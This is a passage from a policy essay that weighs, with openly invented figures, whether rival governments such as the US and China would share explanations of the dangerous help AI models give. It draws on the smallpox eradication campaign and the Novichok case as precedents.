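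0.2(1 − ℓ) + 3ℓ < 1

which means that ℓ must be below about 29%. A government that trusted its rival to keep secrets from terrorists, even if it trusted the rival with nothing else, could rationally share quite dangerous information.

The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1966. The disease endangered everyone, and the two countries worked together against it through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

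### Why they probably would not

The smallpox campaign also gives a reason not to share, because the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during it. A rival that sincerely wants to keep a pathogen away from terrorists can still want to use it as a weapon.

In the example, suppose American officials think that China's armed forces could also learn something from the explanation, and consider this as bad as adding half a percentage point to the annual risk. Sharing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak were below about 11%.

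The United States could also try something safer than sharing the explanation. Its evaluators could test a Chinese model and warn the developers that it gave dangerous help in some area, without saying exactly what the help was. Suppose this vague warning would lead the developers to block enough to reduce the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, with no chance of a leak. The full explanation would then have to do better than 0.6%:

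| What the United States takes into account | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| Terrorists only | 29% |
| Terrorists and China's armed forces | 11% |
| Terrorists only, with the vague warning as an alternative | 14% |
| Terrorists and China's armed forces, with the vague warning as an alternative | None |

In the last row, the full explanation has a total loss of at least 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the vague warning is better even if a leak is impossible. The figures are invented, but alternatives like the vague warning are a serious obstacle to a shared model. Governments can get some of the benefit of sharing from alerts, warnings and common procedures, so sharing the most dangerous details is worthwhile only if the remaining benefit justifies the risk.

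Developers might not believe a vague warning, or might respond to it by blocking too much or the wrong thing. If such warnings regularly failed, the case for sharing details would be stronger.

Events can also make states more willing to share, as the Salisbury attack did for the Novichok agents. An AI-assisted terrorist attack might persuade rivals to share the relevant part of a hazard model, though only after the harm had happened.

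The common interest is weaker for cyberattacks. Both governments want to stop criminals from shutting down hospitals, but each also suspects the other of breaking into its networks. When Bessent described the agreement on military AI, he also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who sees Chinese AI as part of the threat is unlikely to tell China in detail which attacks work.
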